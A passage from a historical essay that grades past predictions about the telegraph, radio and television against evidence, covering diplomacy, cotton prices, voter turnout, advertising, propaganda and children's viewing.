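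The first of these articles mocked the "owlish old-fogyism" of journalists who had doubted the cable. Within a fortnight, on 1 September, the line went dead. Some people called Field a fraud, and the Boston Courier asked whether the cable had been a humbug. The city's committees submitted their report in December, more than three months after the signals stopped, and the city printed it in 1863, during the Civil War. Lasting service began in late July 1866, on the fifth attempt to lay a cable, so anyone who expected results from the 1858 cable was at least eight years too early.

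### War and peace

The prediction that the telegraph would end war was wrong. France and Prussia had been connected by telegraph for years when they went to war in 1870, and most of Europe went to war in 1914. Tiemann's narrower promise, of perpetual peace between Britain and the United States, has held so far. But the two countries had already been at peace since 1815, and they got through their worst crisis of the period with no cable connecting them.

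That crisis began on 8 November 1861, when an American warship stopped a British mail steamer, the Trent, off Cuba and seized two Confederate envoys. The news reached London in late November. The British cabinet demanded an apology and the men's release, and sent troops to Canada. The demand reached Washington in mid-December, and Lincoln's cabinet agreed on its reply at Christmas. The U.S. State Department's *The Trent Affair* lists slow communication among the reasons war was averted, and Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Trent Affair* calls the delay critical. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers Trent Affair* agrees that tempers cooled while the ships were at sea, but gives more weight to both governments' view that a war would not be worth fighting.

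The Trent affair suggests that a working cable might have been dangerous, not just ineffective at keeping the peace. *Under the Wire* (Nickles, 2003), a study of the telegraph's effect on diplomacy, makes the fullest case for this. Nickles found that the faster pace of disputes encouraged statesmen to make more emotional decisions, and that public opinion often pushed towards war when a crisis developed quickly. Officials had complained of this themselves. Edmund Hammond, the senior civil servant at the British Foreign Office from 1854 to 1873, said that the telegraph tempted people to answer off-hand "points which had much better be considered".

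Telegrams mattered most obviously in 1870. A German prince, a relative of the King of Prussia, had secretly agreed to take the vacant Spanish throne. TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics* describes how a cipher clerk in Madrid got a date wrong in a telegram from Spain's envoy. The Spanish parliament therefore went home before the envoy returned, and the secret came out before it could vote on the prince. France objected and the prince withdrew, but the French ambassador then asked King Wilhelm, at the spa of Ems, to promise that the candidacy would never be renewed. The king refused and telegraphed an account to his chief minister in Berlin, Otto von Bismarck, who was free to publish it. Bismarck cut the account until it read like a snub and released it. The French government chose war on 15 July and declared it on the 19th.

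TheArticle argues that in the age of letters the elderly king would have seen a draft and softened it. That is plausible, but Bismarck had first checked that the army was ready, and Napoleon III's court wanted to humiliate Prussia. Two governments so willing to go to war could have found another insult to fight over. The telegraph gave Bismarck his opportunity and left very little time to reconsider.

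The evidence from July 1914 is more mixed. CircleID's *Telegraph 1914 to Twitter 2014* (2014) describes hundreds of telegrams passing between the capitals in the decisive week. Austria-Hungary had no ambassador left in Belgrade, so it declared war on Serbia by telegram. Yellin quotes the historian Luigi Albertini calling this a first. Yet personal telegrams between the Kaiser and the Tsar also delayed Russian mobilisation by a day. The generals' railway timetables would have put the politicians under time pressure no matter how messages travelled.

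Slow news could help start a war as well. The United States declared war on Britain on 18 June 1812, two days after the British government had announced that it would suspend the trade restrictions that Americans resented. A telegraph cable might have prevented that war, although President Madison kept fighting after he heard the news. Europe's great powers avoided war with one another from 1871 to 1914, while the telegraph network grew denser every year. By then every capital had the telegraph, so there is no group of unconnected governments to compare them with. The telegraph probably made war somewhat more likely in 1870, but whether it did so in general is unproven.

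### The price of cotton

The commercial predictions can be tested much better. On 30 July 1866, days after the first lasting transatlantic cable opened, the New York Evening Post forecast that it would "tend to equalize prices" and remove a damaging uncertainty from trade between America and Europe. *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (Steinwender, 2018) tests whether this came true for cotton, which made up more than half of American exports before the Civil War.

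Merchants bought cotton in New York and shipped it to Liverpool to sell to the mills, so they had to guess what the mills would pay when it arrived. Demand rose and fell with wars and peace talks on the Continent. Before the cable, the merchants did not know when demand had jumped, so they shipped too little, and Liverpool's price climbed well above New York's. When demand slumped, they had often shipped too much. The cable cut the delay in news from about ten days to one, so shipments could follow demand more closely.

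Steinwender collected daily prices and shipments for a year on either side of the cable's opening, 604 working days in all. The opening date depended on weather and technical luck, and after so many failures few people expected the cable to work, so merchants could hardly have planned around it. Other changes could still explain a difference between the two years, and the Civil War had ended only three months before her figures begin. She therefore also used delays within each year, which occurred when storms held up steamers or the new cable broke down. Each extra day of delay added 23% to her measure of how far the two prices diverged.

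The average gap between cotton prices in Liverpool and New York fell by 35%, from 2.56 pence a pound to 1.65, and its variance fell by 93%. Average daily exports rose from 460 bales to 632. Cotton was also getting cheaper, so as a share of the New York price the gap shrank only from about 16% to 14%. Steinwender prefers the figures in pence because most shipping charges were based on weight, and she reports that her results hold on either measure. The fall in variance is more impressive than the fall in the average gap. She estimated the efficiency gain at 8% of the value of American cotton exports, with about three-quarters coming from better-timed shipments and the rest from increased trade.

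The Evening Post was right, at least about cotton. The cotton trade was the best organised in the world, and merchants who learned of a price gap had ships ready to exploit it. Andrabi, Bharat and Kuehlwein (2021) point out that the few earlier studies of telegraphs and commodity prices all concern markets separated by water. In British India before the railways, for example, a merchant might have learned of a better price but had no cheap way to deliver the goods.

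The other commercial forecasts were less accurate. The cable of 1858 earned its investors far less than the 20% the Tribune had predicted. Daily news from Europe did not bring financial crises under control either, since panics struck Vienna in May 1873 and New York that September.

### Newspapers and voters

James Gordon Bennett, owner and editor of the New York Herald, forecast in 1845 that papers that merely circulated news would have to "go out of existence", while those with ideas of their own would thrive. He seems to have assumed that the public would get its news straight from the telegraph office. But telegrams were too expensive for ordinary readers, who needed newspapers to buy them. Newspapers became some of the telegraph companies' biggest customers, and the Herald lasted until 1924.

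Bennett also expected faster news to give people a keener interest in public affairs. Late that year a Philadelphia paper, the North American, likewise thought that telegraphy would leave readers hungrier for news. Both were right. Between 1840 and 1852 the distance from each American county to the nearest daily paper with a telegraph link to Washington shrank, often because a company had opened a line hundreds of miles away for reasons unrelated to that county, which makes this a good natural experiment. Where the distance fell by 260 miles, turnout in presidential elections rose by about 3.2 percentage points, from an average of roughly 71%. The effect was larger in counties that already had a newspaper, and neither party gained from it. Small-town weeklies also began to print more about Congress, the presidency and the quarrel between North and South over slavery. This suggests that a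 shared supply of news can make people more aware of what divides them, though it does not prove that the telegraph hastened the Civil War.

The most common complaint was about accuracy. An item in the New York Times of 19 August 1858 called all telegraphic news "superficial, sudden, unsifted, too fast for the truth". Some of it was false. In 1898, when British and French expeditions met at Fashoda on the Nile, General Kitchener telegraphed that the French party was short of ammunition and supplies. It had plenty of both, but its commander had no telegraph line, so Paris heard only Kitchener's version. Letters could also contain false reports, and nobody has counted how many reports were false before and after the telegraph.

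Political bias is easier to measure. New York newspapers founded the Associated Press in the 1840s to share the cost of telegrams. It sold the same reports to editors of opposing parties, so it had good reason to leave opinions out. *Revolutionary Ideas for Radio Regulation* describes how its dispatches replaced the great party papers as the main source of national news. Shaw (1967) studied Wisconsin dailies' coverage of presidential campaigns from 1852 to 1916 and found that bias fell most sharply in the early 1880s, as the papers took more wire news. The telegraph had by then been in use for about forty years, so cheaper telegrams and editors who wanted readers from both parties probably mattered as much as the invention.

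### Markets, clocks and prose

The American communication scholar James Carey made the most ambitious claims for the telegraph in his 1983 essay *Technology and Ideology*. He argued that communication had been a form of transport until the telegraph separated the two, which changed how people thought about space and time. Merchants had made money by knowing that a price was higher somewhere else. When everyone knew every city's price by the same afternoon, that advantage disappeared, and speculators turned to betting on future prices. As Consider This summarises the argument, exchanges then needed standard grades to replace the inspection of actual sacks and bales, because a contract for future delivery concerns goods that nobody has yet seen.

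The cotton trade supports the claim about futures. Transatlantic futures trading is usually dated to 1868 or 1869, soon after news began to cross the ocean faster than ships. The claim about grading fits cotton less well, because New York and Liverpool already used the same quality grades in 1865, before the transatlantic cable opened. Overland telegraphs may have encouraged grading earlier, but so did railways and warehouses that mixed many farmers' crops together.

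Carey treated standard time similarly. On 18 November 1883 North American railways replaced dozens of local times with a few zones, and telegraph operators sent the signal to reset the clocks. The railways wanted the change for their timetables, and the telegraph made it practical. Carey also argued that wire services stripped journalism of local idiom and leisurely storytelling, because every word cost money and had to make sense everywhere. This is probably true of brief dispatches, but long, rambling reports remained common for decades, so the price of telegrams can't fully explain the plainer style.

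### Scores and missed effects

| Claim | Kind of effect | Verdict | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neighbourhood of the whole country (Morse, 1838) | Derivative | Partly borne out: shared news, then civil war | Overestimate |
| A private monopoly could enrich itself and ruin thousands (Morse, 1838) | Derivative | Partly borne out | Overestimate |
| Papers that only carry news will die (Bennett, 1845) | Derivative | Not borne out | Overestimate |
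| Faster news will increase interest in public affairs (Bennett, 1845) | Derivative | Borne out | About right |
| Distant places may have nothing important to say (Thoreau, 1854) | Direct | Not borne out | Underestimate |
| Hostility between nations will end (Briggs and Maverick, 1858) | Derivative | Not borne out | Overestimate |
| Perpetual peace between Britain and America (Tiemann, 1858) | Derivative | Not borne out: peace held, mainly for other reasons | Overestimate |
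| Most people will gain nothing from the cable (Brooklyn press, 1858) | Direct | Partly borne out: few sent cables, many read the news | Underestimate |
| Telegraphic news is too fast for the truth (New York Times, 1858) | Derivative | Undecidable | – |
| News from Europe will moderate financial crises (Courier and Enquirer, 1858) | Derivative | Not borne out | Overestimate |
| The cable will equalise prices and reduce uncertainty (Evening Post, 1866) | Direct | Borne out for cotton | About right |

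The Evening Post's forecast was the safest of these because its writer only had to predict how merchants would use a cable that already worked.

No known forecast from before 1866 mentions transatlantic futures trading or standard time zones. Morse had worried about who would own the wires, but nobody foresaw how few organisations would supply the world's news. *The Grand Telegraphic Alliance*, on the news agency cartel of 1870 to 1914, describes how agencies held near-monopolies over telegraphic dispatches across whole empires. This led people to fear that someone could manipulate public opinion on an enormous scale.

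Diplomats did not expect the telegraph to change their jobs as it did. It helped foreign ministries to centralise decisions, and Sir Horace Rumbold, the British ambassador in Vienna, deplored colleagues who were now "content to be at the end of the wire". According to the Publishers Weekly review of Nickles's *Under the Wire* (2003), diplomats did not always lose their independence.

The people celebrating in 1858 also overlooked how easily a third country could read a telegram. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, cabled an offer to help Mexico recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona if it joined Germany in a war against the United States. British codebreakers read the message, and the American government published it. Congress declared war on Germany that April.

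## What did people expect of radio, and what did it do?

Anyone with a receiver could listen in on wireless telegraphy, and for about twenty years the companies that sold it treated this as a defect. Guglielmo Marconi's company sold a way to send Morse code between two points where no cable could run, mainly between ships and the shore, and a shipping line did not want its competitors to overhear. Broadcasters later took advantage of this openness by sending one programme to everybody who tuned in.

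The idea of sending one programme to many homes was older than radio, as Puskas's telephone service in Hungary shows. By 1916, according to *This Day in Information* (GilPress, 2010), the American inventor Lee de Forest and others were sending news and music by wireless to many listeners at once. On 7 November that year, de Forest's New York station broadcast the presidential election returns and announced the wrong winner before closing for the night.

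Soon after the war, in 1919, Frank Conrad, an engineer at the electrical manufacturer Westinghouse, began playing music over the air in Pittsburgh. His broadcasts were so popular that they led to the country's first radio station, KDKA, in 1920, and by 1923 there were more than 500 (Russo 2020, *Mass Media and Cultural Homogenization*). Jome (1925), in *Economics of the Radio Industry*, still judged that radio which carried the voice was socially "little, if any, more important" than radio which carried Morse code.

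### Sarnoff's music box

David Sarnoff (1891–1971), who later ran the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), usually gets the credit for foreseeing broadcasting. While he worked for Marconi's American company, he sent his superiors a plan to make radio a "household utility", like the piano or phonograph. Families would buy a "Radio Music Box" and put it on a table in the parlour. PBS's *About Sarnoff* says that he also had news, sports and lectures in mind, and that E. J. Nally, the company's vice president, quickly rejected the idea.

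Writers have dated Sarnoff's memo to 1915, 1916 and 1920. As with Carty's world telephone, an earlier date would make the prediction bolder. RCA supplied the familiar text to the historian Gleason Archer for a book published in 1938. Archer never saw the memo itself, but RCA showed him a reply from Nally dated November 1916. The historian Louise Benjamin later found a letter of May 1925 from someone who had searched the files for Sarnoff and found nothing earlier than 1916. Enclosed was a memo that Sarnoff had written to Nally on 8 November 1916, the day after de Forest's election broadcast.

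Sarnoff probably did propose a radio music box in 1916. Nobody has shown that his memo contained everything in the text RCA supplied, and parts of that text may come from a longer proposal he made in 1920. Other people were already broadcasting by 1916. Sarnoff's insight was that ordinary families would buy radio equipment, which until then had mostly interested hobbyists.

Sarnoff wrote that if only one million families, or 7% of the total, bought a set at $75, the business would be worth $75 million. Pierri, who writes about RCA's early receivers, calls his estimate of the number of homes wildly low. It was low in the long run, since *The Psychology of Radio*, by the psychologists Cantril and Allport (1935), puts the number of American homes with sets at about 21.5 million. But Sarnoff offered the million as a cautious case, and RCA's radio sales over its first three years came to $83.5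 million, close to the $75 million he had projected.

### Peace and national unity

In October 1912 Marconi told *Technical World Magazine* that wireless would make war impossible "because it will make war ridiculous". He also expected it to heat houses and fertilise fields within two generations. People had said much the same about war and the Atlantic cable in 1858, but Marconi had more reason to doubt it, because in 1905 a Japanese scout ship had used wireless to report the approach of the Russian fleet before the battle of Tsushima. The First World War began less than two years after his interview, and its navies directed their ships by wireless.

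Americans in the 1920s mostly hoped that radio would unite the nation. Hilmes (2012), in *Radio and the Imagined Community*, found that writers expected it to join remote places to the cities, spread a common culture and bring standard English into immigrants' kitchens. One promised that it would make Americans "a strong and well-knit people". Hilmes points out that they had particular parts of American culture in mind, such as symphonies, sermons and expert lectures. In 1924 the journalist Bruce Bliven described a family whose ten-year-old daughter searched the dial for jazz, which her mother hated. But the mother was pleased that her older children now spent about five times as many evenings at home.

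Cantril and Allport made the boldest political claim, calling radio inherently "a foe of Fascism and of cultural nationalism". They reasoned that its signals crossed borders and social barriers, and that millions of people who heard the same thing at the same time, and knew it, would come to feel equal. Hitler had by then controlled German radio for two years, but they thought dictators who used radio for their own ends were perverting its natural properties.

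Cantril and Allport were more cautious about education. Some educators hoped radio would create a national classroom in which every citizen could hear the finest lectures. Cantril and Allport thought this would probably fail, because a radio lecturer can't see puzzled faces, answer questions or use a blackboard. They were right. Schools used radio lessons as a supplement, and teachers kept their jobs.

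### Who would pay, and who would speak?

Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, told a radio conference in February 1922 that it was inconceivable to let such a useful service "be drowned in advertising chatter". This was more a wish than a forecast, but in 1924 he predicted that if a president's speech became the meat in a sandwich of two patent-medicine advertisements, there would be no radio left.

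AT&T began selling time on its New York station in August 1922. That year, a writer quoted by Hilmes noticed "driblets of advertising" between the tunes. He expected an avalanche that only an act of Congress or another Flood could stop. Congress did not act, and by 1935 advertisers were buying about 30% of American radio time, including most of the best hours, according to Cantril and Allport.

Listeners complained about the advertisements but loved the programmes. During the 1932 election campaign, Hoover, by then president, gave a speech from Iowa that ran far past its allotted hour and into the comedian Ed Wynn's show, which an oil company sponsored. Sixty stations received about six thousand protest calls.

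Broadcasting could have survived without advertising too. Cantril and Allport's figures for 1932 show more than five million sets in Britain, where licence fees paid for the programmes and advertising was forbidden. Hoover was wrong only in thinking that advertising would drive listeners away. Education by Radio, a bulletin published by some American educators, called advertising on the air "a war breeder" because American companies were trying to force it on countries that had none. Many of those countries later allowed it, and no war resulted.

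In a talk published in 1932, the German playwright Bertolt Brecht complained that radio only transmitted to listeners, and proposed that they should be able to speak as well as hear. He thought this would be possible only under a different social order. The Soviet Union did experiment with it to some extent. Cantril and Allport describe special occasions when an ordinary person in Siberia could talk with a high official in Moscow while other listeners followed the conversation. But Soviet radio remained a way for the state to address its citizens, and it was commercial stations in the United States that later filled whole evenings with listeners' telephone calls. Brecht's talk was mainly a proposal, so it gets no grade.

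### The list of 150 effects

The richest single document is a list of 150 entries by Ogburn and Gilfillan, the two sociologists whose definitions of an effect appear in the scoring scheme above. It appeared in their chapter of the President's Research Committee on Social Trends' *Recent social trends in the United States* (1933), a survey that President Hoover had commissioned, and Godin reprints it in full. The list covers wireless telegraphy and telephony as well as broadcasting, under eleven headings that range from religion to transport. The longest section is government and politics, with 25 entries, and the shortest is occupations, with five.

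The list collects observations and reports. Cantril and Allport, who used it as the starting point for a chapter, remarked that it had appeared "without discussion", and Godin notes that Ogburn and Gilfillan measured none of the effects. About fifteen entries contain a phrase such as "it is said" or "perhaps". The list includes opposite effects without weighing them, for example that radio gave women's clubs topics to discuss and that some clubs found it a competitor.

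A defence of the American system in Education by Radio (1933) soon used the list as publicity. It said the committee had found 150 ways in which radio contributed to the nation's progress, but the entries include a declining phonograph trade, noisy loudspeakers and a fad for astrology.

Most of the entries describe things that had already happened, such as aid to ships in distress or the employment of 200,000 people. A few describe experiments, including small newspapers sent by facsimile and milk that stayed fresh for a week after treatment with short waves. Perhaps twenty describe trends that had barely begun, such as the discouragement of dialects and the weakening of class distinctions. Although no entry is in the future tense, these last entries are effectively forecasts, because nobody in 1933 could have observed how far the trends would go.

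To avoid picking favourites, the sample below consists of the first entry and every thirteenth one after it.

| No. | Effect, in brief | Status in 1933 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peoples become more alike | Early trend | Partly borne out |
| 14 | Many more people enjoy music | Present | Borne out |
| 27 | Radio beams keep aviators on course | Present | Borne out |
| 40 | Slightly more textbooks sold | Present | Undecidable |
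| 53 | Knowledge of electricity spreads | Present | Undecidable |
| 66 | City sermons reach the country | Present | Partly borne out |
| 79 | A new form of advertising | Present | Borne out |
| 92 | New occupations, such as announcer | Present | Borne out |
| 105 | Limited wavelengths encourage international agreements | Early trend | Borne out |
| 118 | High officials seem less distant | Early trend | Borne out |
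| 131 | Morning exercises become a bit more common | Present | Undecidable |
| 144 | Broadcast anniversaries aid nationalism | Early trend | Undecidable |

None of the twelve entries failed, and six were clearly right. That is a much better record than the telegraph's admirers had, but four of the six were already true when the list appeared. The best of the sample is number 118. In March 1933, a few months after the list came out, Franklin Roosevelt gave the first of his "fireside chats", explaining the banking crisis to listeners in their homes. Number 66 is only partly right because some of the most popular radio preachers of the next decade were old-fashioned revivalists, whose sermons rural listeners would have recognised.

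The early trends outside the sample did worse. Ogburn and Gilfillan wrote that campaign speeches were becoming "more logical and cogent" and that radio perhaps hampered rumour. They based both ideas on a few years of American broadcasting, before politicians had learned other ways to use radio.

### Did listeners become more alike?

Russo tested the hope of unity by studying the names American parents gave their children between 1924 and 1940. From the late 1920s, national networks supplied the same programmes to stations across the country. Because network stations were mostly in cities, Russo looked at small towns and rural areas far from the transmitters. Whether a signal reached these places depended on how well the soil along the way carried AM radio waves and on how powerful the stations had become. Neither had much to do with the places themselves, so this is a good natural experiment.

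After a network signal arrived, immigrant parents were 6% more likely to give a son a name popular among native-born white families. Russo also scored names by how distinctive they were of white children with native-born parents. The names of children with two foreign parents moved about four points towards the native end of this scale, roughly the change that otherwise came with eight to ten years in the United States. Black families' choices moved the same way, but less. Stations outside the networks had almost no effect, which suggests that the shared national programmes mattered more than radio itself.

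These results partly support the hope of the 1920s. A child's name is a real and lasting choice, but parents can name a son after a baseball player without changing their politics or their church. The convergence was also one-sided, as Hilmes's account would suggest, with immigrant and black families moving towards the habits of native-born whites.

The prediction about speech failed. Cantril and Allport thought it "quite possible" that radio would suppress local dialects, because listeners heard a pleasing standard voice several times a day. Network announcers did adopt a common accent, and some local words disappeared. But *The Atlas of North American English* (2006), by William Labov and his colleagues, found that the accents of several large American regions had been growing further apart. People seem to learn accents through conversation rather than from broadcasts.

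Radio also changed how governments treated people far from cities. In *Radio's Impact on Public Spending* (2004), David Strömberg studied a New Deal relief programme of 1933 to 1935, in which state governors divided money among counties. Counties where more households owned a radio received more, even after he allowed for unemployment, income and other differences. Each extra percentage point of households with a radio raised relief per person by about 0.6%. Richer and better-connected places bought more radios, so he also used differences in reception caused by woodland and ground conductivity, and the effect remained. He argues that listeners knew who had helped them and voted accordingly. Rural counties gained in particular, because newspapers had served them poorly. This is good evidence for the view that radio was a democratic force, though it worked more by making governors compete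 for listeners' votes than by making listeners feel equal.

### Propaganda

Cantril and Allport began their book with an evangelist's visit to Boston. So many people came that the organisers put the overflow in a hall downstairs, where a loudspeaker relayed the service. When the evangelist asked everyone who was glad he was in town to raise a hand, nearly 1,500 people upstairs did so, but only two downstairs. The collection upstairs brought in silver and banknotes, while the one downstairs brought in small change. Nobody from the lower hall seems to have come forward to be converted.

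This helps explain why they expected politicians' emotional appeals to have less effect on people listening at home. They still thought radio could create a "crowd mind" among people who never met. But they did not expect it to lead directly to violence, and wrote that "radio can create racial hatred but not itself achieve a lynching".

The best evidence on radio and Fascism comes from Germany, which had about 3.7 million sets in 1932. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Maja Adena and four co-authors used the position and power of transmitters to predict how well each district could receive the signal, and compared this with how it voted. Before 1933 the government broadcast its own political news and largely kept the Nazis off the air. The Nazi vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 18.3% in 1930, but it grew more slowly where reception was good. Hitler took over the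 stations after becoming chancellor on 30 January 1933, and in the election five weeks later radio helped the Nazis.

The equipment and the listeners were the same in both periods, so it is hard to argue that radio inherently helps or hinders Fascism. Its effect depended on who controlled it and what listeners already believed. Later antisemitic broadcasts increased denunciations of Jews and attacks on them in places with a long history of antisemitism, but reduced them where that history was weak.

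Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Michigan, broadcast weekly to perhaps 30 million Americans without government backing. He supported Roosevelt in 1932 but later turned against him, and by the late 1930s he was openly antisemitic. In *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (2021), Tianyi Wang compared counties where terrain happened to help or hinder his signal. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, a fairly typical difference between counties, cut Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by about two percentage points.

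Roosevelt still won 46 of the 48 states, so Coughlin's influence was real but far smaller than the size of his audience would suggest. It did last, though, and places with better reception of his broadcasts in the late 1930s were more likely to have a branch of the German American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation, and bought fewer war bonds during the Second World War. Radio thus weakened support for the national war effort, though it also brought immigrants' naming habits closer to those of their neighbours.

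The worst case came in Rwanda, almost sixty years after Cantril and Allport's remark about lynching, when the station RTLM urged its listeners to kill members of the Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could receive the station's FM signal with similar ones where hills blocked it, using later prosecutions to measure how many people had taken part. He attributed about 10% of the participation, or some 51,000 perpetrators, to the broadcasts. Much of the effect was indirect, because militia violence also rose in villages near those with reception.

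Prosecutions are an imperfect measure of participation, since local courts may have missed some killers and convicted some innocent people. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that about nine-tenths of the participation would have happened without the station. Radio did not cause the genocide, but it led many thousands of people to take part, which is more than Cantril and Allport thought it could do.

### Scores and missed effects

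| Claim | Kind of effect | Verdict | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless will make war impossible (Marconi, 1912) | Derivative | Not borne out | Overestimate |
| Families will buy radio sets for entertainment (Sarnoff, probably 1916) | Direct | Borne out | Underestimate in the long run |
| Advertising will become an avalanche (American press, 1922) | Direct | Borne out in the United States | About right |
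| Advertising will destroy radio (Hoover, 1924) | Direct | Not borne out | Overestimate |
| Radio will make Americans a well-knit people (American press, 1920s) | Derivative | Partly borne out | Overestimate |
| American radio advertising will breed war (Education by Radio, early 1930s) | Derivative | Not borne out | Overestimate |
| Radio will suppress dialects (Ogburn and Gilfillan, 1933; Cantril and Allport, 1935) | Derivative | Not borne out | Overestimate |
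| Radio is inherently a foe of Fascism (Cantril and Allport, 1935) | Derivative | Not borne out | Overestimate |
| Emotional politics will work less well on the air (Cantril and Allport, 1935) | Derivative | Not borne out | Underestimate of radio's power to persuade |
| Radio can spread racial hatred but not achieve a lynching (Cantril and Allport, 1935) | Derivative | Not borne out in Rwanda | Underestimate |
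| Radio will not become a national classroom (Cantril and Allport, 1935) | Direct | Borne out | About right |

Two of the overestimates, about Fascism and dialects, come from careful psychologists who had a decade of broadcasting to study. They mistakenly assumed that the practices of American stations in 1935 were inherent to radio.

No contemporary is known to have predicted that a county would get more relief money if more of its residents owned radios. Ogburn and Gilfillan came close to the general idea when they noted that political speeches now reached a wide variety of people, but they did not consider that officials might spend public money differently as a result.

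They came even closer to predicting a much larger effect, the electronic computer. Number 120 on their list is the vacuum tube, which they called a radio invention and credited with starting a new science. Their examples of its other uses include levelling lifts and controlling trains. Telephone engineers also needed tubes, so the device would have existed without broadcasting, but demand for radio sets made it cheap and plentiful. In 1945 engineers in Philadelphia finished ENIAC, an electronic computer that contained about 18,000 tubes.

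## What did people expect of television, and what did it do?

Writers described television for decades before anyone could buy a set, so we can compare forecasts made forty years ahead with those made a few years or weeks ahead. In December 1900 Charles Sewall wrote in Harper's Weekly that a child born that year in New York might, in middle age, watch a Broadway procession on a screen in China. Live pictures first crossed the Pacific, to Japan, in November 1963, when that child would have been about 63. Orrin Dunlap, radio editor of the New York Times, included Sewall's forecast in *The Outlook for Television* (1932). He also asked a bishop, a general, a college president and several others to look ten to twenty years ahead.

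Most of these people mixed predictions about when families would own television sets with predictions about how the sets would affect them. The predictions about ownership need separate scores, because someone could be wrong about sales by decades and still be right about the effects.

### How soon would families own sets?

The most detailed early forecast was *The Future Home Theater* by Gilfillan (1912), who twenty years later helped to compile the list of radio's 150 effects. It described two devices. One would send live pictures and sound from a central stage down telephone wires. The other would play films with matching phonograph records, which people could borrow from a public library or ask the library to play down the wire. Gilfillan also made up a programme for an evening in 1930, with grand opera, Shakespeare, a presidential candidate speaking on monopolies, and a baseball championship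 between Winnipeg and Gary.

Gilfillan expected the electric version to be in most homes within twenty years, and thought the main obstacles were human rather than mechanical. But the mechanical obstacles were greater. Nobody built a practical electronic camera until the 1930s, and most American homes did not have television until 1954.

By 1932 experts could see television, but they still disagreed widely about how many homes would have it. A Chicago engineer told Dunlap he could not imagine a million sets in American homes, while a broadcasting organisation's statisticians expected 11 million by 1942. De Forest, the radio inventor, had been "very skeptical" in 1926, but by 1932 he thought most well-to-do homes in the populous parts of the country would have television within ten years.

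On 20 April 1939, at the New York World's Fair, Sarnoff announced the birth of a new industry and compared television to "a torch of hope in a troubled world". The speech is in his *Pioneering in Television* (1946), a booklet that his company subtitled "prophecy and fulfillment", so it probably leaves out his worst predictions. Sceptics pointed out that a station had been on and off the air from the Empire State Building for eight years. The New York Times had reported in March that showmen did not expect television to compete seriously with radio, because people had to keep their eyes on the screen and the average American family had no time for that.

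For a while the sceptics looked right. Sets were expensive, and RCA had promised only about two hours of programmes a week. Federal regulators refused to allow commercial broadcasting until manufacturers agreed on technical standards (Udelson, *The Great Television Race*, 1982). They allowed it in 1941, but the war soon stopped production. Once families could easily buy sets, they made time to watch. *The Age of Television* (Bogart, 1956) called television Americans' main leisure-time companion, and by 1970 the average household had a set on for almost six hours a day.

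| Forecast of adoption | What happened | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| In most homes by 1932 (Gilfillan, 1912) | 1954 | Too soon by 22 years |
| A million sets is unimaginable (Chicago engineer, about 1932) | A million by 1949 | No date given |
| 11 million sets by 1942 (broadcasting statisticians, about 1932) | Fewer than 10,000 in 1942; 11 million in 1951 | Too soon by 9 years |
| In most well-to-do city homes by 1942 (de Forest, 1932) | Probably about 1950 | Too soon by about 8 years |
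| "May soon be widely used" (federal report, 1937) | Mid-1950s | Too loose to grade |
| Cable in 32% of homes by 1980 (cable trade association, about 1970) | About 20% in 1980 | Too soon by 2 or 3 years |

The war explains some of the error in the forecasts for 1942, but even without the war, television sales could hardly have reached millions in the year after regulators allowed commercial service.

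### What did families give up?

Gilfillan thought the home theatre would become the chief recreation in most people's lives and would "strike right and left among our institutions". He expected nearly all theatres, cinemas and orchestras to disappear, and the novel and short story to lose their standing. Sarnoff, by contrast, told Hollywood in May 1931 that film companies "need experience no alarm", because people are gregarious and would still go out. He had a commercial interest in saying so, since RCA then controlled a film studio.

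American cinemas sold about 90 million tickets a week in the late 1940s and about 40 million in 1960. Television was only part of the reason, since attendance started to fall before it had reached most towns, as young couples moved to the suburbs and had children. Sarnoff's reassurance was still poor advice for cinema owners. Gilfillan overestimated how much television would displace, and orchestras in particular survived.

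The advertising executive Bruce Barton told Dunlap that television would change newspapers and magazines but not replace them. He was broadly right, although several big general magazines lost their advertisers to television. Collier's, which had published a lot of short fiction, closed in 1957, and Life stopped weekly publication in 1972.

Siepmann (1950), in *Radio Television and Society*, worried more about everyone watching the same thing. He compared broadcasting with atomic energy and wrote that private life was giving way to communal life, as most people came under "simultaneous common influences" every day. Bogart reports that half of Americans watched Mary Martin play Peter Pan on 7 March 1955. But shared viewing on this scale lasted only about a generation. In the introduction to his 1972 edition, Bogart already expected viewing to become personal, as radio listening had, once families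 put second sets in bedrooms and cable gave them more channels.

Bogart combined the results of many surveys and concluded that television had changed how people spent their time but had not transformed their values. He called it "a wholly neutral instrument in human hands". His conclusion about time is well supported, but the one about values is much harder to establish from interviews. People who bought sets early were different from people who didn't, and comparing the two groups will not reveal a value that shifts slowly in everyone.

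### Children

Hopes for television in education were high. Gilfillan thought the state would probably require a set in every house, for the same reason that it made children go to school. George Cutten, president of Colgate University, wondered in 1932 whether attending classes would become as obsolete as the buggy. But Dunlap correctly expected television only to supplement "teacher, books and chalk".

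By the 1950s parents and politicians were more worried about harm. They thought television would keep children from reading and doing homework, and that violent programmes would turn some of them into delinquents. A Senate subcommittee held hearings on this in 1954. In 1956 Bogart remarked that there was "more opinion than evidence" on whether programmes disturbed children.

In *Television and the Child* (1958), Hilde Himmelweit and two colleagues studied more than 1,800 English children, matching those who had television with others of the same age, sex, social class and intelligence who did not. They also tested children in Norwich before and after the city got a transmitter. Children with sets watched for about two hours a day. They read fewer books at first, but their reading later recovered, and they were no more aggressive than the others. The brighter children among them fell slightly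 behind at school.

In *Television in the Lives of Our Children* (1961), Wilbur Schramm, Jack Lyle and Edwin Parker reported on about 6,000 children in ten North American communities. They compared two similar Canadian towns, only one of which had television. Six-year-olds in the town with television had vocabularies about a year ahead of those in the other town, but the advantage had disappeared by age twelve. The researchers concluded that most television was probably neither harmful nor particularly beneficial for most children.

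Neither team could rule out hidden differences between families or between towns. A licensing freeze later happened to provide a better test. In September 1948 regulators stopped licensing new American stations while they sorted out signal interference, and did not resume until 1952. Some cities therefore got television years before others of similar size.

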